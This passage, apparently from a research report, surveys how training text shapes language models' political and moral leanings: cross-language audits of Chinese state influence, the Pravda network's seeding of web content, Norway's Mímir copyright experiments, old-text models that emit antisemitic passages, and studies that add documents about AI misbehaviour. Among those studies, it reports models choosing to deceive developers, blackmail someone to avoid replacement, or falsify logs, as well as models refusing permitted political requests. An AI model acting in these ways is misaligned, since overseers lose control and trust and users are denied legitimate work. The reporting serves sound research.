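The team extended the test to 828 questions about six countries, using a language model as judge. For questions about China, the Chinese answer was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The gap was wider for the more capable model in each family. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, which fits the friendly coverage those governments get in Chinese state media.

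Researchers' questions may not resemble what people really ask, so the team also used 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites and 822 real prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, the collection of conversations that Bhatia and colleagues used for fine-tuning. The Chinese answers were again more favourable. Such questions are rare, however. The team estimated that about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics, and that some 30% of those, or about one in 200 of all the Chinese conversations, sought information or an opinion. About half of the political conversations asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, which could spread a model's slant to other readers.

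### Thirty-seven other countries

The sixth study covers 37 countries that each have at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Most of the Polish or Thai text in a corpus therefore comes from one country, unlike text in Arabic or Spanish. For each country, the team asked models roughly 134 questions in both English and the national language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, which scores countries from 0 to 100.

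The models described the governments of countries with less press freedom more favourably in the national language than in English. For the freest countries, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models were sometimes less favourable in the national language. The pattern held with five other measures of media freedom. It was weaker for questions about named leaders, especially with Claude, which tended to avoid judging politicians.

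### Six imperfect designs

Nobody outside the companies can run the decisive experiment, which would be to train a commercial model twice, once with state media in the training data and once without. Waight and colleagues concede that none of their six studies settles the question, but argue that state influence best explains the results of all six.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
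|---|---|---|
| Shared passages in CulturaX | Scripted text gets into a public corpus | Companies may filter it out |
| Completed phrases | Commercial models have seen official wording | Seeing it may not change their answers |
| Extra training of Llama 2 | Such text can change a model's answers | Commercial training is larger and more mixed |
| Answers in Chinese and English | Commercial models show the predicted gap | Another difference between the languages may cause it |
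| Real users' prompts | The gap does not depend on the researchers' wording | The cause is as uncertain as before |
| 37 countries | The pattern is not peculiar to China | Press freedom goes along with many other things |

This is a reasonable way to argue, because a rival explanation has to account for several findings at once. But the last three rows all depend on comparing languages through translation, mostly with a language model as judge, so the six findings are not independent, and one flaw in that method could affect all three.

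The most natural alternative explanation is that people who write in Chinese think better of China, with or without propaganda. The Llama experiment suggests that this is partly right, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable. But general goodwill doesn't explain why scripted news had a larger effect than other news on similar topics. It could explain why the gap varies with press freedom only if people in less free countries wrote more warmly about their governments than people elsewhere, and if they do so because criticism is dangerous, the state is still the cause.

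The gap could also come from English-language coverage. If writers in every national language were equally mild about their own governments, while English-speaking journalists were harsh only about the repressive ones, the models would show the same correlation without any propaganda in their training data. To test for this kind of problem, the researchers repeated a sample of the questions with Spanish and Chinese in place of English. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese as the comparison. Chinese media are unlikely to be harsh about the government of Tajikistan, so this result makes English-language coverage a much less convincing explanation.

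Post-training is harder to rule out as an explanation. Companies may tune their models less thoroughly in Turkmen than in Swedish, which could make answers in Turkmen blander and more polite about everybody. But the models did not show the same pattern on questions about the United States, which counts against this explanation. If weaker tuning instead leaves answers closer to the corpus, then post-training affects the size of the gap, but the slant still comes from the data.

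Companies might also have taught their models to be careful about governments that punish criticism. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, offers some evidence of this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). It asked ten models for political material about five countries that restrict political speech and five that are more permissive. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that the models refused 34% of requests to criticise the first group and 14% of requests to criticise the second. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting a monarch when it refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, although the testers were in Australia.

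The board asked its questions in English, so this caution can't depend on the language of the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, which suggests that developers have a good deal of control over how cautious their models are. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports that the board could not determine the cause, but suggested both biases in the training data and companies' concern about liability. The two kinds of evidence are about different behaviour, since a model that declines to make a flyer about Xi is being cautious, while one that describes China as a democracy is giving an opinion.

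A language model that rates favourability might itself be biased. GPT-4o judged the answers of GPT models, and Claude Opus judged those of Claude models. The researchers corrected the Chinese-English results with a sample of human labels and found little change. Using a different judge for Claude's answers in the 37-country audit also made little difference. The human test covered only GPT-3.5, but its result of 75.3% is close to the model judge's 72.6% for the same system on similar questions.

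### Influence without intent

Waight and colleagues name two main limits of their work. They can identify only part of what the state influences, and they can't observe a commercial model that has never seen state media. They also warn that companies could close the gap between languages without removing the state's influence, for example by internally translating every question into English.

They believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintended. The dates of the scripted articles, 2012 to 2022, support this, because almost all of them were written before ChatGPT existed, and for human readers. But officials elsewhere may now see a reason to write for machines. State outlets also have an advantage without planning it, because they don't depend on subscribers and can leave their articles free to copy. If independent newspapers put up paywalls or block crawlers while official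 sites stay open, the official share of a corpus rises without any new propaganda.

The team expects the influence to be strongest when an institution produces most of the text on a subject, repeats the same wording, and works in a language that is scarce online and spoken mainly in one country. The influence doesn't require censorship. In a smaller study, the team asked three models in 56 languages when children should receive particular vaccines, and compared the answers with the official schedules of 59 countries. Where the national schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the correct national timing about 8% of the time when 60% of the language's speakers lived in the country, and about 17% of the time when 98% did.

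The same test showed a larger American influence. Even where a country's own advice differed, the models gave the American timing 51% to 69% of the time. A parent who asks in a national language is therefore more likely to get the US authorities' advice than the local health ministry's. American health advice is probably the most plentiful online, so this could happen without any government manipulating anything.

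### A repeat on newer models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. The team has since repeated three of the studies on models available in early 2026, though newer models have now replaced those too. In *Model Audit*, all nine models described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The nine included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

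Across the 37 countries and China, the correlation between press freedom and a more favourable answer in the national language was −0.89, with a 95% interval of about −0.80 to −0.94 from sampling error alone. The relationship is strong and unlikely to be an accident of which countries qualified, but it does not establish causation. For most of these models, *Cross-National Audit* averages the verdicts of six judges, which removes some noise and makes the result depend less on any one judge's slant.

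The team changed one rule, on how to treat refusals. In the original paper, the judge assessed a refusal like any other answer, and it usually lost to a substantive one. The repeat excludes any question that a model refused in either language. This prevents refusals from creating a gap, but it may remove the most sensitive questions, and more of them for some models than for others. In the cross-national test, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

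Newer models also completed more of the memorised phrases, as one would expect of larger models, but the size of the increase is uncertain. *Memorization Evidence* scored old and new models with a new method that looks for the correct ending anywhere in a model's output. However, the new models could write up to 256 tokens and the old ones only 64, so the new ones had more room to produce a match. The new models also received an instruction to continue the text without comment. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within one model is safer, and in that comparison models again completed the state phrases at least as often.

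### Models built under Chinese rules

A model from China may give answers that favour the government because of its training data or because of the rules on AI services, which can lead a company to tune the model or block its answers. Official text in the training data should affect answers in Chinese most, whereas a rule about the model's behaviour should affect answers in any language.

DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly fits the second description. Its Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones only 59% of the time, a lower figure than most of those for the older American models. *Model Audit* explains that this is because its English answers were already strongly favourable. They described the political system with the official phrase "whole-process people's democracy". In comparisons between models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China in both languages. An earlier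 DeepSeek model, R1, had given more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions.

In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news and put them to R1 and an OpenAI model in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. They checked the 7,200 answers for Chinese propaganda and anti-American sentiment. R1's answers contained the most of both in simplified Chinese, less in traditional Chinese and almost none in English. This difference between languages looks like an effect of training data.

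The two findings on R1 are compatible, because an English answer can be milder about China than GPT-4o's without containing anything a reader would call propaganda. The questions also differed. One team asked directly about leaders and institutions, where regulators are strictest, while the other removed the political context from its questions. R1's slant may therefore come partly from tuning on sensitive subjects and partly from Chinese training text on other subjects.

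Refusals are easier to explain, because a model refuses when someone has trained it to or when a filter blocks its answer. A model that has never read about an event will usually guess or get it wrong. In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions on Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%.

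Refusals of this kind are also easier to remove. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 topics that China censors. The new version discussed these topics freely. R1 had probably already learned much of what it refused to discuss, because 40,000 prompts can't teach a model modern Chinese history from scratch. Some of the new version's knowledge may still have come from Perplexity's examples.

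False answers have more ambiguous causes. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* describes a test in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked five Chinese models about ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The models repeated or failed to correct the claims 60% of the time. This could result from tuning, from a corpus in which nobody contradicts the claims, or from both. China's security rules for training text make these causes even harder to separate, because the same government limits what a developer collects and what the finished model may write.

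### The Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected deliberate seeding comes from Russia. In February 2024 Viginum, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference, exposed a network of 193 websites that copy articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The network, now known as Pravda, has since targeted more countries, in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites attract few human readers and are awkward to use, the non-profit suggested that their real audience might be web crawlers. It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

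In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim neutrally, with a leading question, and as someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked directly to one of the network's articles.

Those links show how the text got there. Many chatbots search the web and summarise what they find. Text that a model learned in training comes without a source, so a chatbot that links to a Pravda page has most likely just retrieved it, perhaps only hours after the network published it. The company can stop this by blocking the site, but it can't easily remove what a model learned in training. NewsGuard's result is therefore mainly evidence about search, whereas Waight and colleagues used phrase and language tests to look for effects of training.

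Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the grooming account in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to a Pravda site, often to warn that a claim was unverified. Most of these references came in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers attribute them to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little except propaganda.

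The designs of the two tests explain some of the difference between their results. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a propagandist, and all of them concerned claims that the network was already promoting, so the test was bound to produce high rates. The other test's thirteen questions are too few to estimate how often ordinary users see such material, and the team asked them only in English, where data voids should be least common.

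Neither test shows how much Pravda text is in any model's training data. The network's methods are poorly suited to getting it there, because most of its articles are copies, which developers remove as duplicates, and Common Crawl favours sites with many links from elsewhere. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found almost 2,000 links to the network in articles on Wikipedia, which developers trust as a source. But those links only lead readers and crawlers to Pravda's pages and do not add the pages' text to Wikipedia.

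A data void around a new claim about a small town in Ukraine lasts a few days, until reporters get there, but a language with few independent newspapers may have voids on most political subjects all the time. Blocking a list of Pravda domains would do little to fill these lasting voids. Paying for reporting in the language, or collecting the reporting that already exists, would help with both search and training.

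## Experiments with library and archive collections

Norway's government now pays for newspaper text so that the National Library can train language models on it, and it ordered an experiment before settling on a price. In November 2023 the organisation representing Norwegian rights holders demanded compensation for the use of their work in generative AI. A month later the Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the library to investigate "the value of copyright-protected material" in training Norwegian models, and to consider a payment scheme in light of the results. The full instruction appears in *The project “MIMIR” on copyrighted content* (2024), from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). NTNU and the University of Oslo joined the library on the project, called Mímir, and the team had six months to finish it.

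### From legal deposit to 17 models

Norwegian law requires the library to collect and preserve published material, according to NTNU's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts*. A corpus made from that collection is still selective. In *Operationalizing a National Digital Library*, Kummervold, de la Rosa and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier model that the library built from its own holdings. They excluded everything scanned between 2006 and 2008, because the text-recognition software had misread too much of it, and very short documents such as cartoons and picture books. They estimated that 83% of the remaining text was in Bokmål and 12% in Nynorsk, the two official forms of written Norwegian, while Sámi, Danish, Swedish and traces of other languages together made up 1%.

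The Mímir team adapted these methods to build two corpora. The base corpus had 40.1 billion words. It left out the copyrighted books and newspapers in the library's collection but kept pages from the open web, many of which are also in copyright. The extended corpus included those books and newspapers and had 82.1 billion words.

The team trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each. For each corpus, it trained one model from scratch and another that started from Mistral 7B, an existing model from a French company. These four models each processed about 160 billion words, so they went through the base corpus about four times or the extended corpus about twice. The team then made nine copies of the base model trained from scratch and trained each on roughly 25 billion more words of one kind of copyrighted text or a combination of kinds. It produced the remaining four models by fine-tuning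 the first four on 5,000 example instructions.

The team's technical report, *The Mímir Project* (2024), gives these changes in average score, relative to the base model trained from scratch:

| Copyrighted text | Size of the set, in billions of words | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, from the start of training | Extended corpus, 82.1 | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
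| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Untranslated books and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.40% |

Adding newspapers alone produced nearly all of the gain. Fiction was the only addition that lowered the average, so the 4.7 billion words of translated books did no harm overall. The model with extra fiction produced the most varied text but had the worst grammar and punctuation. The team called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate whose novels can run for hundreds of pages without a full stop.

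The ranking of the kinds of text is less certain than the precise scores make it look. The copy of the model trained on fiction went through its text more than five times, but the copy trained on newspapers did so only about twice. None of the 17 models was the base model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary text, so some of the gains may simply come from longer training. The copyrighted text also made less difference to the models that started from Mistral, which did best overall.

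### Fairness, and the questions nobody asked

The researchers grouped their 28 tests into nine skills, including translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. The category closest to model values combined truthfulness with fairness, meaning whether a model's answers discriminate between groups. Among the models trained from scratch, the extended version ranked above the base version in this category. Among those that started from Mistral, the base version came first of all four models and the extended version tied for last. In their commentary, however, the researchers name the extended Mistral version as the leader, which contradicts their own table. They also warn that the overall difference between the two Mistral versions is very small and may not be statistically significant. These results don't support any conclusion about whether Norwegian books and newspapers make a model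 fairer.

The tests did not cover political or moral attitudes, because the ministry had asked what the rights holders' work was worth. A better summary or translation has obvious value to someone deciding on a payment, but a change in a model's attitude to the monarchy or the oil industry does not. A novel that changed the model's attitude to marriage would therefore count only if it also affected performance on one of the 28 tasks. The team acknowledges that it also lacked good tests of creative writing, which may have tilted the evaluation towards "more commercially valuable and automation-prone tasks".

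The library had used political material in tests before. Kummervold and colleagues checked whether their model could tell if a speech in parliament came from the right-wing Progress Party or the Socialist Left. It scored 81.8, compared with 78.4 for Google's multilingual model. The test did not measure whether the model favoured either party's arguments.

Mímir's nine copies would suit a test of attitudes because they share a starting point and differ only in the text they were last trained on. Most of the computing, 270,000 hours on graphics processors, is already done. Researchers could put Norwegian voting-advice questions to the copies trained on newspapers, on fiction and on nonfiction, and see whether the answers differ.

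### The agreement with the newspapers

The Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material* (2025) states that in March 2025 officials were still working out principles for an agreement on such training. That December, the National Library of Norway signed one with Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of writers and publishers. Rights holders receive 45 million kroner a year (somewhat over US$4 million), rising with inflation, according to Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026). The library's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026) states that the library may train on newspaper articles that are at least a year old. The agreement does not cover books, magazines, the specialist press or pictures.

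Limiting the deal to newspapers fits Mímir's results, although the agreement doesn't give them as the reason. Its preamble claims that Mímir "established the substantial value" of copyrighted training data. That claim is fair for models trained from scratch, but too strong for models built on someone else's. The National Library of Norway evidently expects to release some models of the second kind, because the template in its *NB-License* (2026) has standard wording for them. The agreement with Kopinor doesn't cover the earlier training of such models. A model that the state presents as Norwegian could therefore have been trained in large part on text that nobody in Norway chose or can inspect.

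The library decides which newspapers to use, but publishers can withhold a whole title or individual articles. Every three months they may also list items for removal from the corpus because of privacy, defamation, copyright or any other reason they consider relevant. The library insisted that the remaining material be "representative in terms of volume, language, genre, and time period", and it can terminate or renegotiate the agreement if it isn't. This condition doesn't cover political viewpoint, so it could still be met if all the newspapers of one political tendency withdrew.

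The National Library of Norway's licence for the finished models also focuses on protecting publishers' income, and its terms do not affect the models' opinions. It permits commercial use but forbids users to deliberately recreate training text or to offer services that mainly replace access to the newspapers.

### Models trained only on old texts

Other researchers train models only on text from before a certain year, so earlier decisions about what to print, keep and scan determine the whole corpus.

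In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Digitised books from Harvard's library supply 97.7% of the tokens, and most of the rest comes from the British Library. Another 0.07% comes from the proceedings of London's central criminal court, which record the speech of people who would never have published a book.

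Post-training such a model is awkward because example answers written today would bring in today's language and attitudes. Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if all its words came from a particular old passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They tuned one version on 1,030 examples and another on 287,860. Some modern influence remained, because a present-day language model judged which examples were good enough to keep.

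Some facts from after the cutoff date also got into the training data. Asked about Czechoslovakia, TypewriterLM correctly said that it became a republic in 1918. An earlier version referred to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced these answers to a survey of American mineral resources and the journal of the House of Representatives, both long-running series. The catalogue gave only the year each series began, so later volumes passed the date filter.

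Luo and colleagues asked the model to define nine words whose meanings changed during industrialisation, and found a mixture of older and newer senses. The model defined "coach" in the older sense, as drawn by horses, but "train" in the newer sense, as drawn by a locomotive. The study did not measure attitudes, but they warn that modern social values could have leaked in too and would be harder to detect than a date.

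The same difficulty affects talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. Luo and colleagues note that it correctly named the US president of 1936. They also say that its post-training used feedback from a modern AI, which they argue unavoidably introduces modern habits. If the tuned version of talkie gives a tolerant answer about race or religion, the tolerance could come from a book of the 1920s or from the AI that helped tune it.

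### Prejudice in the Polish models

The most direct evidence on attitudes comes from untuned models. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three of them, with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters, on 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. Renting the computer cost about $104. For most of that period Poland was divided between Russia, Austria and Prussia, and 62% of the scanned documents come from Austria-Hungary, mostly from Kraków and Lwów. The collection of the Jagiellonian Library in Kraków supplies 78.6% of the text.

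The corpus also depended on which texts were accessible. Poland's National Library has the best collection of newspapers and magazines from the period, but Kocur could not use it because the library's server blocked access to the text in the summer of 2026. By November anyone could download the public-domain text without a login, but that was too late for these models.

The models contain little information about the world after 1918. Kocur asked the largest one when the Berlin Wall fell, and it answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

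Kocur also gave the two larger models the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", referring to Austria's Polish province. The 107-million-parameter model continued with a stock figure of the period's antisemitism, a Jewish tavern-keeper who encourages drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest model wrote in the style of a population study and invented the numbers. Its text put 700,000 foreign Jews in the province, then three lines later gave 82,000 as the province's total Jewish population at an earlier time. The phrase itself makes such material likely, so these samples show only that the models can produce it.

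To find out how often the largest model produces prejudiced text when the prompt doesn't invite it, Kocur collected 2,577 of its continuations of neutral openings. Of these, 320 (about 12%) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of the 320 and judged three to be prejudiced. That suggests roughly one prejudiced passage in every hundred continuations, but with so few cases, the top of the plausible range is seven times the bottom. Automated judging didn't settle the rate. Five modern language models applied the same written criterion to an earlier version of the list and called anywhere from 6.3% to 39.9% of the passages prejudiced.

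The prejudice almost certainly comes from the corpus, because these models were trained on practically nothing else and had no post-training. But Kocur did not count how often the corpus expresses such views, so the models could be reproducing the prejudice at the same rate, exaggerating it or toning it down.

### Surviving print and past opinion

Even a model that copied its corpus perfectly might be a poor guide to what people once thought. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Surviving writing is a biased sample, and published writing in particular reflects the experience of elites. It is also unclear whether a model of texts can be a model of the writers' minds. People wrote with an editor, a censor or a customer in mind, and most people in 1850 published nothing.

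The Chronologic benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Many questions describe a particular writer, because people in the 1870s disagreed as much as people do now. One question is how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, to be answered as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have answered it in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had taken the lead years before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from a government commission of 1882, which held that Macaulay's advocacy had been decisive. Both texts are authentic, but an archive that had kept only the commission's report would give a model one-sided evidence about the past.

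Underwood and colleagues scored models in two ways. They first checked whether a model assigned the highest probability to the authentic answer. The untuned talkie did best of the open models, picking the right answer to 24.9% of the questions that call for a passage in a specified voice. A version of talkie trained on web text got 13.6% right. They then had models write their own answers and scored these on a scale where real passages from the period average 90. The tuned talkie scored 32.9 on these questions, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4.

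A modern commercial model is therefore better at playing a Victorian than a model trained only on old books. But this skill is weak evidence of the model's own values, since a novelist can write a convincing bigot without being one. The modern models also tended to caricature the past, adding "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have used them and making women exaggeratedly pious.

Talkie's tuned version wrote prose that sounded on average 12.6 years too modern for the date requested. Underwood and colleagues think this is because later decades probably make up more of the training data, since publishers produced more books as the century went on.

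### Changing the archive and keeping the model

Researchers who choose the whole corpus can change one part of it and train the same kind of model again. Liu (2026) did this with classical Chinese in *Lüshi-1840*. The main model has 983 million parameters and was meant to be trained only on books composed before 1840. Chinese court officials compiled the chronicle of each reign after it ended, and the chronicle for 1821 to 1850 was not ready until 1856, so the corpus had little official material on the two decades before its cutoff.

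Liu tested the model on a history of the Qing dynasty compiled after 1911 and measured how hard each entry was for it to predict, relative to a modern model. By this measure, events after 1840 were 1.38 times as hard to predict as events up to 1820. The difficulty was already rising in the 1820s, where the court chronicles end.

Liu then trained smaller models with the same design on different corpora. Adding the later court records lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models' results began to diverge in the 1820s, when the added records begin. This is good evidence that official record-keeping can change what a model predicts well. The test did not measure whether the model also reflected the court's view of rebels or foreigners.

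A corpus can contain unexpected material even when the researcher assembled it personally. Liu first dated books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. This method assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty because of his surname. The resulting corpus mostly stopped at 1644 but contained scattered twentieth-century material.

All these models are small by current standards, which limits what researchers can learn about their attitudes. Kocur's 107-million-parameter model turned a count into a mayor within four lines of a story, so it is unlikely to keep to a consistent position on women's suffrage. Post-training also makes a large difference. When Luo and colleagues asked talkie about historical events from before its cutoff, it described and dated 2.9% of them correctly before tuning and 34.5% afterwards. If tuning changes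 recall this much, an untuned model's prejudices are a poor guide to how an assistant trained on the same books would answer.

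## Experiments that add value-laden documents

Governments seldom control more than a small part of the text a model learns from. A ministry or company in that position needs to know how much a small addition can change a model's values, and whether later training reverses this.

Most controlled experiments of this kind use documents about AI. The web has many stories and essays in which an AI deceives its makers or resists shutdown. A model trained on them and then told "You are an AI assistant" might predict that it should behave the same way. AI safety researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. They call an action misaligned when it goes against what developers or users intend, such as deceiving them or seizing resources.

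### One per cent of the training text

Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, at about $35,000 each. Every model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The baseline model used this data unfiltered. For a second model, the researchers used a keyword filter to remove the 9% of documents that used common AI terms or described machines behaving badly, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. The third and fourth models got the unfiltered data plus about 1% of synthetic documents on how AI systems behave, which were negative for one model and positive for the other.

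The team designed these documents to match its test, which included 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each one, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI facing a similar choice acts badly, and about as many in which it acts well. The documents looked like research papers, news reports, lectures or film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. Another 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, had no matching documents.

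The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action, before and after post-training. In the last four rows, the added documents appeared either only in midtraining or in an extra billion tokens, half of them synthetic, at the end.

| Documents about AI | Matched questions, before | Unmatched, before | Matched, after | Unmatched, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual amount (baseline) | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
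| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Negative, throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Positive, throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Negative, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Positive, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Negative, last billion tokens | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Positive, last billion tokens | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Before post-training, the positive documents cut misaligned choices by 36 points on the matched questions and by almost as much on the other questions. Negative documents spread throughout training had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the others. Negative documents added late in training had a much larger effect on both, although they contained less than a tenth as much synthetic text.

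The baseline figure is the least reliable because that model had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position, which pulls a score towards 50%. Some of the fall from 45% to 31% after filtering may therefore come from a weaker position bias. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, so their error margins cover the wording of the questions but not the variation between training runs. Neither problem could easily produce a drop to 9%.

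It is less clear how far the effect reaches. Even the unmatched questions were close to the documents, because the same language model had written both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and about the same dangers. Documents further from the test were much less effective. One such set consisted of out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a loyal artificial companion for Huckleberry Finn. The researchers note that most of the text in stories is plot and scenery, but concede that the targeted documents' resemblance to the test may be the main reason for the difference. The positive documents hardly changed the models' scores on five broad personality traits.

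### What survived post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 preference pairs. The gap between the baseline and the model with positive documents throughout shrank from 36 points to 22, so about three-fifths of the effect remained.

Post-training made every model with positive documents worse, especially the one that had received them in midtraining. Tice and colleagues say this happened because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned dangerous or toxic user requests, while the added documents and the test were about an AI deceiving people or seeking power for itself.

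The model given negative documents throughout training ended up at 27%, below the baseline's 35%, while the two models given them late stayed well above the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The result could also be chance, since there was only one run per model.

A developer can reach similar scores without these documents. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which never saw them, picked the misaligned action 15% of the time. When the instructions described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, its predecessor Olmo 2 picked it 8% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given positive documents throughout training. The Olmo models differ from the experimental ones in many other ways, so these results aren't evidence against the documents' effect, but they do suggest that better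 general training can reduce misaligned choices as much.

The effect persisted through further training on neutral material. After another 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models' scores were about the same as they had been after post-training.

### The same documents in a stronger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a larger test of these documents. Tomek Korbak's team started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 positive documents (340 million tokens), a second on the same number of negative ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training, which rewards a model for working out correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The team left out safety training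 because it could have masked or magnified the documents' effect.

On the original two-option questions, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller than in the first study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models scored much better than the small models had, which left less room for the documents to affect the scores.

The seven chat tests had less in common with the documents. They included tests of compliance with OpenAI's published rules, tests of deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The copy with positive documents scored about the same as the copy with negative documents on five of the seven. It did better in the blackmail scenario and worse on a benchmark of concern for people's well-being. Both copies did at least as well on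 every chat test as the copy with no added documents.

Tests where the model acted as an agent showed no consistent pattern. The copy with positive documents behaved best in tests of colluding with another agent and falsifying logs, but worst when it had to verify a long document. On average, the three copies did not differ significantly. OpenAI has no firm explanation for the reversals. It hypothesises, among other possibilities, that either kind of document makes the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent, which helps the model learn good behaviour from later training.

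Several differences in design could explain the weaker results. OpenAI used 340 million tokens of documents, compared with 5.5 billion for the small models that received them throughout training. But 500 million tokens at the end of training were enough to affect a small model, so the amount alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The documents' share of the training text may matter more. OpenAI doesn't publish how much text its model was trained on, but if it was 10 trillion tokens, the documents made up about 0.003% of it, compared with 0.09% for the late documents in the first study.

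Timing probably explains less, because OpenAI's documents and the late doses in the first study both came just before post-training. Post-training differed most. Tice and colleagues used conversations and preference pairs, some of them about safety, and no reinforcement learning. OpenAI used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and its models reasoned before responding to each test. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which weakened the effect.

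One of the researchers behind the documents replied that the effect on the questions closest to the documents had lasted through heavy reinforcement learning, and that some of the more closely related agent tests had improved too. The team had put the documents together in about three days to answer a narrow question, and the researcher expected better ones to do more. But the researcher also accepted that negative documents mostly helped as much as positive ones, probably because both made the subject more prominent. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to push a model in a chosen direction, because if favourable and unfavourable accounts of a behaviour have the same effect, the added text raises the issue without determining which side the model takes.

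Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got a stronger result with its own material. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AIs. This cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Fiction can therefore work, at least in a more capable model and when the stories give a character's reasons as well as its actions.

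The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning. But Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. Post-training also required less data. Kutasov and colleagues cut the average rate of misbehaviour in three related scenarios from 22% to about 1% with 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises someone facing an ethical dilemma.

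### Compassion for animals

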